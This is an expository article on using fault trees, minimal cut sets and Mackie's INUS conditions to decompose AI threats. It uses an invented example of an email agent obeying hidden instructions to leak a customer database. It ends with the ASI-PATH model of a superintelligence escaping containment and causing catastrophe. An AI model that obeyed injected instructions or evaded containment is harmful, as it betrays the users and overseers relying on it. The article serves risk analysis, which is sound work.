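# Fault trees, minimal cut sets and INUS conditions as formal models of AI threat decomposition

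## Fault trees and the decomposition of AI threats

Threat decomposition is the practice of breaking a feared outcome into the conditions that would have to hold for it to happen. In the study of risks from artificial intelligence (AI), the outcome is usually a large one, such as a system helping a novice build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. These conditions, or prerequisites, are the capabilities, dispositions and circumstances that the harm requires, according to the scenario. An analyst lists them, tests those that can be tested, and then draws a conclusion about the whole threat, often that it is real or that the evidence rules it out.

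Analysts break AI threats into prerequisites because they can test many of these without causing the catastrophe itself. No one will have a model attack a national power grid as a test, and the worst outcomes have no accident record from which to estimate a frequency. But a laboratory can have a model attack a simulated network, or send it a thousand trick instructions and count how many it obeys. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modelling as both laying out the causal steps from a source of risk to a harm and estimating how likely and severe the result would be. They object that public estimates for AI mostly measure only what a model can do. In their view, a capability score is only an input to a risk model, because it leaves out who would use the capability, against what target, and by what path.

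Reaching a verdict from the tests therefore requires an account of how the prerequisites combine. A negative finding, meaning evidence that a prerequisite is absent, counts strongly against the harm if every route to the harm requires that prerequisite, but may count for very little if there is another route. A list of prerequisites doesn't distinguish these cases. Reliability engineers use fault trees for this problem. Philosophers of causation have a related notion, the INUS condition, and social scientists use necessary condition analysis for requirements that come in amounts. We start with fault trees because they have the most analytical tools.

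### From missiles to reactors to AI

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from one unwanted event and works downward, through logic gates, to the combinations of smaller events that would cause it. H. A. Watson devised the method at Bell Laboratories in 1962, in a study of the launch controls of the US Air Force's Minuteman missile. The Minuteman analysts drew only three trees, one each for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a "fault launch". According to Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, careful analysis of those three events led the analysts to examine the whole of a very complex system.

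The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault trees. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as an inspiration for AI risk modeling because it showed that analysts could split a complex failure into observable sub-events, assign each a probability, and combine these through the tree's logic to estimate the probability of the whole failure. The paper also credits the nuclear industry with inventing the method, although it was first developed for a missile system. The *Fault Tree Handbook*, still a standard introduction, grew out of a course taught to the Commission's staff and contractors from 1975.

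NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recounts that an early calculation gave such a low probability of mission success that the agency became reluctant to use quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986.

### The parts of a tree, and a small invented threat

The top event is the unwanted event at the root of the tree. The basic events are the leaves, which the analyst does not break down any further. In a tree for an AI threat, a basic event is usually the presence of a prerequisite. Vesely and colleagues warn that an overly general top event makes the analysis unmanageable, while an overly specific one gives too narrow a view. An analyst who wants a probability should stop decomposing at events for which data can be obtained, which for AI means events that a person can test or look up.

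The gates sit between the root and the leaves. An AND gate's output occurs only if all of its inputs occur, while an OR gate's output occurs if at least one of them does. These are the two basic gates, but there are others, including a common type whose output occurs when at least k of its N inputs occur.

The discussion below uses an invented example. A company assigns an AI agent, a language model that can run programs and send messages on its own, to answer customer mail. The company worries that an outsider will hide an instruction in a message and that the agent will follow it.

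```
T   The agent sends the customer database to an outsider
    within the next year
    AND
    ├── A   The agent obeys instructions hidden in its mail
    └── G   The agent can read the database
            OR
            ├── B   The agent holds a password to the database
            └── C   The agent is able to break in without one
```

The tree assumes that some outsider will try and that the agent can send files out. Its three basic events happen to cover the three kinds of prerequisite: A is a disposition, B is a circumstance and C is a capability. The company can investigate each without losing data. It can check A by emailing the agent hidden instructions in an isolated copy of the office, B by reviewing the list of passwords it has issued, and C by testing the agent against a dummy server.

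The inputs to the AND gate, A and G, together cause T, whereas the inputs to the OR gate, B and C, are more specific versions of G. For example, "the agent holds a password" is a more specific way of saying that the agent can read the database. Vesely and colleagues emphasize this distinction and use it to detect badly drawn trees. If the inputs to an OR gate look like causes of its output, an AND gate is probably missing. Suppose someone put "the database server has a security flaw" under G, next to B. A flaw gives access only to an agent skilled enough to exploit it, so the flaw and the skill belong under their own AND gate.

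Real fault trees often combine one necessary event with several alternatives. In *PFL*, Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2023) analyse an oil and gas pipeline in which one kind of corrosion needs water and at least one of three substances: hydrogen sulfide, oxygen or carbon dioxide. Keeping water out prevents this corrosion, but the pipe may still corrode without oxygen because either of the other two substances is enough when water is present.

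### Structure function and cut sets

To do anything systematic with the tree, write 1 for a basic event that occurs and 0 for one that does not. The structure function takes those ones and zeros and returns 1 if the top event occurs. For the invented threat it is

φ(a, b, c) = a AND (b OR c).

Three basic events have eight combinations of ones and zeros, and φ equals 1 for three of them: A and B only, A and C only, and all three.

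A cut set is a set of basic events that together suffice for the top event, so the cut sets here are {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}. A cut set is minimal if removing any member leaves a set that no longer suffices. {A, B} and {A, C} are minimal, but {A, B, C} is not, because it still suffices without B or without C.

With eight combinations anyone can check this by eye. With forty basic events there are about a trillion, and engineers expand the tree by algebra instead. They write AND as multiplication and OR as addition, begin at the top event, and replace each gate by its inputs until only basic events remain:

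- The top gate is an AND, so T = A · G.
- The gate below it is an OR, so G = B + C. Putting that in gives T = A · (B + C).
- Multiplying out gives T = A · B + A · C.

Each product in the last line is a minimal cut set.

Usually the expansion is messier, because the same basic event turns up in several branches. In a worked example of Vesely and colleagues, a reactor gets its water through two pumps side by side and then a single valve. Write V for "the valve fails closed" and P and Q for "pump 1 fails" and "pump 2 fails". A clumsy but correct tree for "no water reaches the reactor" comes down to

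T = (P + Q + V) · (V + P · Q),

which multiplies out to six products. Two rules then clear away the debris. An event multiplied by itself is just the event, so V · V is V. And a product that contains a shorter product is redundant: if a shut valve is enough to stop the water, "a shut valve and a failed pump" is no separate way for the water to stop. What remains is T = V + P · Q. Either the valve fails, or both pumps do.

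An analyst can draw many equivalent fault trees for one problem, but they all have the same minimal cut sets. This is useful for AI threats, because two teams rarely draw the same tree. They can compare their cut sets to tell whether they disagree about the threat or only about how to draw it.

All the trees so far are coherent, meaning that adding a basic event can never prevent the top event. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, point out that any tree built only from AND and OR gates has this property, since it contains no negations. A non-coherent tree needs a NOT gate or something equivalent. Suppose that an agent able to break into the database always tried to, and that any such attempt set off an alarm that froze the agent's outgoing mail. Then a company with A and B present would lose its data, but adding C would prevent the loss.

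*Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey of more than 150 papers, notes that engineers tend to treat an incoherent tree as a sign of a modelling mistake. It is less clear that this would be right for AI, where a basic event as broad as "the model is highly capable" could help an agent break into a server and also help it see through the hidden instruction. It is probably better to split such an event in two, but the analyst has to notice it first.

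The dual of the minimal cut set is the minimal path set, a smallest set of basic events whose joint absence is enough to prevent the top event. Here the minimal path sets are {A} and {B, C}.

### The probability of the top event

A fault tree becomes a quantitative model only when someone assigns probabilities to its basic events. For the invented threat, suppose A has probability 0.2, B has 0.3 and C has 0.1, and assume for now that they are independent, so learning about one would not change the probabilities of the others.

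Work up from the bottom. The probability that at least one of B and C holds is 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.37. (The subtraction is there because the case where both hold has gone in twice.) The AND gate then multiplies by the probability of A:

P(T) = 0.2 × 0.37 = 0.074.

Adding the probabilities of the three combinations for which φ equals 1 gives the same answer, 0.074. A and B without C has probability 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054, A and C without B has probability 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.014, and all three together have probability 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006.

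Exact calculation is laborious for a large tree, so engineers usually add up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets instead, a method called the rare event approximation. Here {A, B} has probability 0.06 and {A, C} has 0.02, so the approximation gives 0.08. This is too high by 0.006, the probability that both cut sets occur at once. Vesely and colleagues estimate that the approximation is generally within 10% of the true value when the result is below 0.1, and that any error overstates the risk, which safety engineers prefer to understating it.

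The shortcut becomes inaccurate when the events are not rare. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of ten independent minimal cut sets, each with a probability of 0.1. The true probability of failure is 0.65, but the cut set probabilities sum to 1. Ruijters and Stoelinga also describe an intermediate formula, which subtracts from 1 the product of the probabilities that each cut set does not occur. This formula is exact only when no basic event belongs to more than one cut set. In the invented threat, A belongs to both cut sets, and the formula gives about 0.079 instead of 0.074.

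Another engineering habit that works badly for AI threats is ignoring long cut sets. Analysts of large trees often do this because many components seldom fail together. This is sensible for independent components that each fail one time in a thousand, since three of them fail together one time in a billion. But the prerequisites of an AI threat are often more likely than not. If a cut set contains six independent prerequisites with a probability of 0.8 each, they all hold with probability 0.26, which is too high to ignore.

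### Where independence enters

The figure of 0.074 assumes independence in two places. At the OR gate, the assumption determines the small correction, 0.3 × 0.1. It matters little there, because the simple sum of the two inputs never underestimates the gate's probability, however B and C are related. It matters much more at the AND gate, where the probabilities are multiplied. In general, P(T) equals the probability of A times the probability of G given A. Using 0.37 for the second factor assumes that an agent that obeys hidden instructions is no more likely than any other agent to have a way into the database.

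That could easily be false. Imagine that the company's administrator is careless with probability 0.2. A careless administrator leaves off the filter that screens incoming mail, and also hands out passwords freely. Let A have probability 0.6 under a careless administrator and 0.1 under a careful one, and let B have 0.9 and 0.15. Averaged over the two kinds of administrator, A still comes to 0.2 and B to 0.3, exactly as before, and C stays at 0.1 throughout. Yet the probability of the top event is now

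0.2 × 0.6 × 0.91 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.235 = 0.128,

which is more than 70% higher. (The figures 0.91 and 0.235 are the chances of B or C under each administrator.) Every basic event has the same probability as before. An analyst who measured each of them perfectly and then multiplied would still get 0.074.

Adding up the probabilities of the cut sets overstates the risk a little, but multiplying the probabilities of events within a cut set understates it, possibly by a lot, when the events tend to occur together. Vesely and colleagues call independence an "optimal condition" and say that if a tree has no single-event cut set, its calculated probability is useful mainly for comparing one design with another, since the real probability may be quite a bit higher. The invented threat has no single-event cut set, and neither do most published AI scenarios, which tend to require several events together.

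The extreme case is an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event. In Ruijters and Stoelinga's example, that event has probability 0.1, so the gate's probability is also 0.1, but multiplying the inputs as if they were independent gives 0.01. Boolean algebra removes the duplicate when both inputs carry the same label, but not when an analyst enters one underlying ability under two names, tests it twice, and multiplies the two low probabilities.

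### Four assumptions

The method as set out here assumes that the tree is complete, that every event either happens or does not, that the basic events are independent, and that the diagram contains no loops. The independence assumption affects only the calculated probabilities, so the minimal cut sets of the invented threat are {A, B} and {A, C} however the basic events are correlated. The other three assumptions affect both the probabilities and the cut sets.

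Completeness is a demanding requirement. Vesely and colleagues say that the faults in a tree "are not exhaustive" and cover only those the analyst judged most credible. These omissions may be tolerable for a reactor, because people designed its parts and know roughly how each can fail. Jackson and colleagues think this condition does not hold for the most advanced AI systems, which have general-purpose abilities and work in open-ended settings. The invented tree is also incomplete. An agent with no password and no ability to break in might write to an employee and ask for the file. If this is D, then {A, D} is a third minimal cut set, and a company that found B and C absent could not conclude that it was safe.

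Yes-or-no events in a fault tree are a poor fit for things that vary by degree. A valve that fails to open is easy to include, but one that opens partway is harder because it can open by any amount. "The agent is able to break in" poses the same problem. The agent might succeed only one time in fifty, only with a week to spend, or only against an old server. Someone has to choose a threshold for recording the event as 0 or 1, and a test with a smaller budget than a real attacker's can produce a 0 where the attacker would succeed.

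A fault tree must be acyclic, meaning that no event may lie beneath itself through any chain of gates. Despite the name, it need not be a tree, since two gates may share an input. Caltais and colleagues, who translate fault trees into a standard kind of causal model, note that such models usually have to be acyclic, because the equations then have exactly one solution for any given starting conditions. Suppose that an agent that breaks into a server (B) finds passwords there (C), and that an agent with passwords can reach the tools it needs to break in. Then B holds if C does, and C holds if B does. It is consistent for both to hold or for neither to hold, and the gates don't determine which is true.

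## The house fire: INUS conditions and minimal cut sets

Philosophers arrived at much the same structure as the fault tree while trying to define a cause. In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) argues that most of what people call causes are neither necessary nor sufficient for their effects, although the obvious definition of a cause requires both.

Suppose a house catches fire, and investigators blame a short circuit at a certain spot. On Mackie's account, they mean that the short circuit belonged to a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the fire. The set also included inflammable material nearby and the absence of a good sprinkler in the right place, so the short circuit was not sufficient on its own. But the other conditions in the set would not have started a fire without it. The investigators also know that the set as a whole was not necessary, because an overturned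 oil stove could have started a fire too.

Mackie calls such a part an INUS condition, an Insufficient but Necessary part of an Unnecessary but Sufficient condition. He concedes that "necessary" is slightly too strong, since some other event might have filled the same place in the package. "Non-redundant" is more exact, because the rest of the package no longer suffices if the part is removed and not replaced.

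### The definition

Write A for the short circuit, B for the inflammable material and N for the absence of a sprinkler. The combination ABN is a minimal sufficient condition, meaning that it suffices for the fire and has nothing in it to spare. Now let X stand for B and N together, and let Y stand for all the other minimal sufficient conditions, joined by "or". Then A is an INUS condition of the fire, P, if

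(AX or Y) is necessary and sufficient for P,

while neither A nor X is sufficient by itself.

Mackie speaks of INUS conditions only where the whole list of packages that would start a fire, joined by "or", is also necessary for a fire. Even a complete list might not meet this requirement, because some fires might start without any sufficient set of conditions. People assume without noticing that this doesn't happen with house fires. It is a stronger assumption for a language model whose output depends partly on random draws, because the model may leak a file in one run and not in the next, with every condition that an analyst would think to list unchanged.

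The definition also requires that neither X nor Y be empty. X is empty if A suffices alone, and Y is empty if there is only one package. Mackie uses the phrase "at least an INUS condition" to cover all four possibilities: (AX or Y), (A or Y), AX and A. He needs the phrase because people can often tell from the evidence that A is at least an INUS condition long before they know what X and Y contain.

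A single pair of observations can do it. Suppose the mail agent from the invented threat above leaks the database in an isolated test. The testers take away its password, change nothing else, and see no leak. Then no sufficient condition was complete in the second run. Any sufficient condition that leaves out the password was therefore incomplete in the first run too, because the two runs agree on everything else. But the first run did leak, so some sufficient condition was complete, and it must include the password. The password is at least an INUS condition of the leak. (This is Mackie's version of the Method of Difference, which goes back to John Stuart Mill. It assumes that the proviso holds and that nothing else relevant changed between the runs.)

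The testers have learned nothing about the agent's other ways into the database. That may not matter if they want to show that the threat is real, since they have seen one complete package. To rule the threat out, they would need to know what is in Y.

### The causal field

Every causal claim takes some background as given, which Mackie calls the causal field. In his example, exposure to radiation may explain why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier, but it can't explain why he developed it when other exposed men did not, because exposure is then part of the field and doesn't distinguish him from the others. The choice to treat a feature as a condition or as part of the field is largely arbitrary, but a feature can't be both at once.

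The analyst also doesn't have to rule out absurd events, because they fall outside the field. A nuclear explosion just after the short circuit would have prevented an ordinary house fire, but the package doesn't need to include "no nuclear explosion".

In the mail-agent tree, the field includes the assumptions that an outsider will try to cause a leak and that the agent can send files out. It could also include the company's monitoring software. If it does, a finding that no leak is possible holds only for agents under that monitoring, and the tree doesn't show what would happen without it. Evidence can also fall outside the field. Mackie remarks that someone studying the causes of influenza in humans may set aside a proposed cause's failure to produce it in rats. Likewise, a test of a model without its tools may have little bearing on a threat whose field is the same model with them.

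### The fire as a fault tree

To keep the tree small, suppose the stove stands beside the faulty wiring and nothing else in the house can start a fire.

```
P   The house catches fire
    AND
    ├── B   Inflammable material lies nearby
    ├── N   No sprinkler covers the spot
    └── G   Something gives off enough heat to light it
            OR
            ├── A   The wiring short-circuits
            └── S   The lighted oil stove overturns
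```

The minimal cut sets are {A, B, N} and {S, B, N}. A minimal cut set is exactly a minimal sufficient condition in Mackie's sense, relative to the field. In his formula, X is BN and Y is SBN. Every member of a minimal cut set is at least an INUS condition of the top event. Mackie's proviso corresponds to the assumption that the tree is complete.

Mackie's sufficient condition for the fire includes a negative factor, the absence of a sprinkler. The fault tree can represent this without a NOT gate because "no sprinkler covers the spot" is a basic event, and adding it never prevents a fire. Mackie's formula also allows a factor to appear positively in one sufficient condition and negatively in another, which no coherent tree can represent.

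Building a fault tree also requires more knowledge than making one of Mackie's causal claims. The analyst has to specify what X and Y contain to build the tree, but only has to know that some X and Y exist to make the claim. Mackie compares this to knowing that someone is at the door without knowing who.

### Three meanings of "necessary"

The claim that a threat needs a prerequisite can mean three things, and its absence shows something different under each.

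A prerequisite is *necessary outright* if it is in every minimal cut set, as inflammable material is for the fire. Mackie's example is the yellow fever virus. A person who receives the virus may be immune, but no one gets yellow fever without it. If such a prerequisite is absent, the top event does not occur, provided that the tree is complete and the case lies within the field.

*Necessary to a route* means that the prerequisite is a non-redundant member of at least one minimal cut set. Calling something an INUS condition implies only this. Sound wiring closes one route to the fire but leaves the stove route open. How much closing a route lowers the risk depends on the other routes. In the mail-agent tree, the chance of a leak was 0.074, assuming the three events are independent. Learning that the agent holds no password closes exactly one route and lowers the chance to 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.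 Learning that the agent can't break in also closes exactly one route, but lowers the chance only to 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

A factor was *necessary on the occasion* of a past event, or "necessary *post factum*" in Mackie's term, if it was in every minimal sufficient condition present at the time. He illustrates this with a cricket match. A team's wicket-keeper, who fields behind the batsman and is also a good batsman, is injured during the match. He can't bat in the second innings, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either the loss of his batting or the dropped catch would have been enough to lose the match, so neither was necessary. But the injury caused both, and without it the team would have won.

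The short circuit can be necessary in one of these senses and not in another. If the stove stayed upright on the night of the fire, the short circuit was necessary on the occasion, and the investigators can truthfully tell the owner that the house would not have burned without it. An owner who concludes that new wiring would make the house fireproof has misunderstood them to mean "necessary outright", since an overturned stove could still start a fire. If the stove had also overturned that night, the short circuit would not have been necessary even on the occasion.

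A condition that is necessary for the top event is necessary on every occasion when the top event occurs, and a condition that was necessary on some occasion is necessary to at least one route. Neither implication holds in reverse. An incident report that traces a failure to one missing safeguard supports the claim that the safeguard's absence was necessary on that occasion, but it usually gives no information about routes that the incident did not take.

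### What caused a failure that has happened

Engineers mostly use fault trees to work out what could go wrong, but Caltais and colleagues use them to explain failures that have already happened. They draw on the theory of actual causality developed by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. An analyst tests a candidate cause by changing it in a model, sometimes while holding other variables fixed, and checking whether the outcome changes. The theory's three versions, the original, the updated and the modified, differ in which variables the analyst may hold fixed and at what values.

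The running example is a canal lock in Utrecht that opens for migrating fish. Members of the public watch an underwater camera feed online and ring a virtual doorbell when they see fish. The lock's operator can watch the feed too. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails (E), or if the public (P) and the operator (O) both fail to act. The minimal cut sets are {E} and {P, O}.

The modified version has the simplest rule for basic events. Take those that occurred, and look for a smallest set whose removal would have prevented the top event. Any such set is a cause. If the set has one member, that member belongs to every minimal cut set that occurred, which is exactly Mackie's "necessary on the occasion". If all three failures occur at once, no single failure qualifies, and the causes are the pairs {E, P} and {E, O}. (A worked example in the paper names {P, O} instead. This seems to be a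 slip, since the power failure would still have kept the lock shut.)

Two of the paper's theorems connect these causes to cut sets. Theorem 8 states that if the members of a minimal cut set are the only basic events that occur, each is an actual cause of the top event under all three versions. Theorem 9 covers cases where other basic events may also have occurred. Every member of any minimal cut set that fully occurred is still an actual cause under the original and updated versions, but not always under the modified one. For example, when all three failures occur at the lock, E, P and O are each a cause under the updated version, but none of them alone is a cause under the modified version.

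The converse of Theorem 9 holds if no two gates share an input, or if the tree is simply a list of its minimal cut sets under one OR gate. In such trees an event is a cause, under the original and updated versions, only if it belongs to a minimal cut set that fully occurred. Elsewhere, the shape of the tree can matter. Suppose an engineer draws the lock failure as an AND gate over two OR gates:

(E + P) · (E + O).

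The left bracket could be "no signal comes from the public" and the right one "the operator takes no action". Multiplying out gives E + P · O, so the cut sets are unchanged. If the electricity and the public fail while the operator is alert, P is not a cause in the first drawing, because it feeds only the gate "the public and the operator both fail to act", which does not occur. In the second drawing, P feeds "no signal comes from the public", which does occur, so P is a cause of the shut lock under the original version of the theory.

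The updated version rules out P in both drawings, but Caltais and colleagues give another pair of equivalent trees for which it also gives different answers. Only the modified version's answers depend on the cut sets alone. They defend the dependence on shape, arguing that a gate in a causal model represents a real event, which someone could bring about or prevent directly. The event could also happen for a reason the modeller missed. If the operator's screen broke, for example, "the operator takes no action" would be true even though neither E nor O was, and the public's failure to ring would then matter.

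Two teams whose trees have the same minimal cut sets therefore agree about which negative findings rule out a threat, but after an incident they may still disagree about what caused it.

### Pre-emption

The simplest difference-making theory of causation says that one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. It is associated with the philosopher David Lewis, although his later accounts were more elaborate. The standard difficulty for this theory is backup causes, a problem Lewis called pre-emption. If an assassin shoots someone while a second assassin stands ready in case the first fails, the victim would have died even without the first shot, but that shot still caused the death.

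Pre-emption is awkward for Mackie too. In his example, Smith and Jones commit a crime on behalf of an organization whose head would otherwise have sent someone else. Let A be their action, X the other conditions needed alongside it, and Z the organization's readiness to send others. Then AX and (not-A)Z are each sufficient for the crime. The second condition was not met, because A happened. Mackie infers that A was necessary on this occasion, although the crime would have happened without it.

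That inference leaves out a third sufficient condition. X and Z together guarantee the crime whether or not Smith and Jones act, and neither X nor Z does so alone. XZ is therefore a minimal sufficient condition that was present and doesn't contain A, so by Mackie's definition A was not necessary on the occasion. Strevens (2007) reports in *Mackie Remixed* that Mackie later reversed his view, in a 1974 book that denied that the action of Smith and Jones caused the crime and gave it only the weaker label of "producing cause".

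Strevens thinks this concession was unnecessary. He requires only that a cause be a non-redundant part of some set of conditions that are all true and together suffice for the effect. It still counts as a cause if another set makes it redundant. In his example, a prince throws a cannonball at a jar and breaks it, while the sultan's mother stands by with a second ball in case he misses. The prince's throw, the jar's position, the clear path between them and the laws of physics suffice for the breakage. This set doesn't include the backup thrower, and without the prince's throw the remaining conditions don't suffice, so his throw is a cause.

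The requirement that every condition be true also keeps unused backups from counting as causes. Suppose the sultan's mother throws a moment after the prince, and her aim is perfect. Her throw would suffice only if the jar were still in place when her ball arrived, but the prince's ball has already broken it. In a harder case, the prince's throw is off target, but his ball collides with hers in mid-air, and the collision knocks his into the jar and hers away. Any sufficient set that includes his throw must now include hers, and hers would have broken the jar without his. Strevens argues that his throw is still not redundant, because hers would suffice without it only if nothing had interfered with her ball, and his ball did.

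Fault trees tend not to distinguish these cases, because their basic events are often standing abilities rather than acts. Suppose the mail agent logs in with its password but could also have broken in. Both minimal cut sets have occurred, since "is able to break in" was true, so the tree doesn't show which method the agent used. We could replace the ability with the act of breaking in. But if the agent breaks in only when it has no password, the tree needs a NOT gate and is no longer coherent.

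Which route the agent took hardly matters for ruling out a threat. The password caused the leak, as Strevens's account implies. But if the company had revoked the password, it would still have lost its data, because the agent could have broken in instead. The agent's unused ability to break in therefore deserves as much of the company's attention as the password.

### Markers that pass for causes

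In another, more damaging example from Mackie, factory hooters in Manchester sound at five o'clock, and workers in London, who can't hear them, stop work at the same moment. If the hooters sound and no fault set them off, it must be five o'clock, so the London workers stop. The sounding is therefore part of a minimal sufficient condition for their stopping, which makes it an INUS condition by the 1965 definition. But it is only a marker, which accompanies the real cause without contributing to the effect.

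An AI threat model can go wrong in the same way. Suppose every agent known to obey hidden instructions also does badly on a public set of trick questions, and an analyst puts "fails the trick questions" into the fault tree in place of "obeys hidden instructions". While the correlation lasts, passing is some evidence of safety. But once a developer trains an agent on those questions, it may pass and still obey hidden instructions.

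Mackie's 1965 paper contains part of a remedy. To check whether a suspected cause merely accompanies its supposed effect, one can look for cases in which one occurs without the other. For example, the Manchester hooters might sound at noon, when Londoners keep working, and fail to sound one day at five, when Londoners stop anyway. Such observations remove the reason for calling the hooters a cause. But as Mackie admits, they do not strictly refute the claim that something is an INUS condition. The hooters' sounding still qualifies as one, because "the hooters sound and no fault set them off" is still sufficient for Londoners to stop work.

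Strevens solves the problem by adding causal connection to the definition. A condition may enter the sufficient set only if it describes a real causal influence on the effect, a law through which that influence works, or a background circumstance that the law requires. The sound from Manchester doesn't reach London, so the hooters can't enter the set. But the account now presupposes causal facts and no longer explains causation in other terms. An engineer can accept this easily, since a fault tree is supposed to come from knowledge of how the parts of a system act on each other. This is a bigger problem for an analyst who has only a table of which models passed which tests.

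### Coincidence analysis

Baumgartner (2009), in *Uncovering deterministic causal structures*, tightens the definition instead. In addition to Mackie's requirement that each sufficient condition be minimal, he requires the list of alternative conditions to be minimal, so that removing any one would leave some instance of the effect unaccounted for. He builds this rule into coincidence analysis, a method for inferring Boolean causal structures from a table of cases. It finds sufficient conditions, removes their redundant parts, then removes redundant alternatives and treats what remains as causes.

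One of his example tables happens to have the structure of the hooter problem. Here it is with new column headings, and with "yes" and "no" in place of his ones and zeros:

| K: fault sets off Manchester hooters | F: it is five o'clock | M: Manchester hooters sound | D: London has a fire drill | L: London stops work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
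| yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| yes | no | yes | no | no |
| no | no | no | yes | yes |
| no | no | no | no | no |

The analysis of L goes as follows:

- **Find the possible effects.** The top two rows differ only in D. Nothing else in the table could account for that difference, so D can't be an effect of the other factors. Similar pairs of rows exclude K and F, which leaves M and L.
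- **Find the minimal sufficient conditions for L.** There are three: F, D, and M without K. The last is the spurious one.
- **Remove redundant alternatives.** "F or D" covers every row in which London stops work, so "M without K" can go. F can't go in its place, because the second row has no fire drill and has a fault in Manchester, and only F covers it.

L therefore occurs if and only if F or D does. By the same steps, M occurs if and only if K or F does. So five o'clock (F) is a common cause of the hooters sounding (M) and of work stopping in London (L), and the hooters do not cause anything in the table.

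The stricter rule also repairs Mackie's treatment of Smith and Jones. AX and (not-A)Z already cover every case of the troublesome third condition, XZ, so the rule removes XZ, and Smith and Jones's action is again necessary on the occasion. The rule removes nothing from a coherent fault tree whose basic events can occur in any combination, because each minimal cut set can occur with no other cut set complete and is therefore indispensable. Redundancy appears when an analyst includes a marker among the basic events, because a marker cannot vary independently of what it marks.

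Coincidence analysis needs data that meet strict conditions. Each factor must be yes-or-no, so abilities that come in degrees need a threshold first. No unlisted cause may vary in a way that affects the outcome. The analysis reaches a single answer only if the table also contains every combination that the causal structure allows. For example, if we delete the four rows with a fault in Manchester, F and M are equal in every remaining row, so "M or D" fits London's behaviour exactly as well as "F or D". A table of AI systems could easily have such gaps if newer models improve on most tests together, because few systems would then have a marker without the real prerequisite, or the prerequisite without the marker.

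Mackie acknowledges that if A is at least an INUS condition of P, then P is at least an INUS condition of A, provided that A also has a necessary and sufficient condition. To tell cause from effect, Baumgartner requires at least two alternative causes for each effect. For example, if it is five o'clock, London stops work, but if London has stopped work, it could be five o'clock or there could be a fire drill. If the table included only one cause, the cause and effect would always occur together, and the data wouldn't show which produced the other.

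Philosophers have continued to add conditions. De Souter (2025), in *A reductive INUS theory of causation*, examines a later, stricter theory by Baumgartner and Christoph Falk, in which a cause must also still count as a cause when analysts add more factors to the table. She finds a causal structure that still can't be identified using the theory. Auxiliary factors aside, A helps to cause B, and A and B together cause C. B has a second possible cause, Y. Whenever B occurs without Y, A must have been present, so "B without Y" can stand in for A. Two incompatible models then fit the data equally well, and in one of them the absence of Y is a cause of C. De Souter proposes excluding such models with a further non-redundancy condition from Zhang and Zhang.

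Her example is plausible for AI threats, where one ability often helps at several stages. Programming skill might help an agent both break into a server and copy out its data. If so, even a complete and accurate table of test results could fit more than one causal structure, and an analyst would need some knowledge of how the agent works to choose between them.

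## ASI-PATH: a fault tree for catastrophe from superintelligence

Coincidence analysis needs a table of cases, and none exists for a catastrophe that has never happened, so an analyst has to build the fault tree from arguments. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) builds one for the scenario in which an AI improves itself until it can overpower humanity. The model, ASI-PATH, first appeared online in 2016. Its structure comes from the literature of the time, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

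The scenario starts with a seed AI, which can make a better AI by improving its software or hardware. The better AI makes a better one still, and so on. This process, called takeoff, ends in a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The superintelligence gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination, and uses it to cause a major global catastrophe such as human extinction.

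### The upper gates

In words, the top three layers of the model are:

```
T   A superintelligence causes a major global catastrophe
    AND
    ├── L   A superintelligence gains a decisive advantage
    │       AND
    │       ├── P   Takeoff to superintelligence is possible
    │       ├── S   Humans create a seed AI
    │       └── C   Containment fails
    └── R   The superintelligence acts unsafely
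            AND
            ├── H   Human attempts to make its goals safe fail
            ├── N   The AI does not make its own goals safe
            └── D   Nothing deters it from acting unsafely
```

Every gate is an AND, so the algebra takes one line:

T = L · R = P · S · C · H · N · D.

The tree has one minimal cut set, with six members. Each member is necessary for the top event, so each forms a minimal path set by itself. At this level, finding that any one of them is absent rules out the top event. Barrett and Baum write that if any condition is missing, either there will be no takeoff or the superintelligence will not cause a catastrophe.

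However, one of the six conditions follows from another. The paper describes a seed AI as one capable of becoming superintelligent through self-improvement. If humans have built one (S), takeoff must be possible (P), so P is redundant by Mackie's test. This doesn't affect which findings rule out T, but it matters when someone multiplies the conditions' probabilities. Suppose a forecaster thinks that takeoff is possible with probability 0.5 and that humans will build a seed AI with probability 0.2. The probability of both is 0.2, because S implies P. Multiplying the two gives 0.1, which counts the doubt about takeoff twice.

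### The lower gates

The paper breaks down S, C and H further. P, N and D remain basic events.

A seed AI (S) could be one of several things:

- an AI with roughly human-level general intelligence, which might emerge from a network of AIs or in some other way
- a specialist that is good at AI research and worse than humans at most other things
- a neuromorphic AI, whose design copies part of the human brain
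- some other novel design
- an emulation of a whole human brain, which requires scanning the brain, translating the scan into a digital form, and running the result
- some other kind of seed AI.

S has seven minimal cut sets if we count the two routes to general intelligence separately. Six contain a single event, and the one for brain emulation contains three.

Containment (C) covers both limits on takeoff and measures to confine an existing superintelligence. The paper lists six ways for takeoff to get past its limits. Takeoff can be fast or slow, and more hardware, better hardware or better software can drive either kind. A superintelligence can be uncontained either because its makers did not try to contain it or because it escaped.

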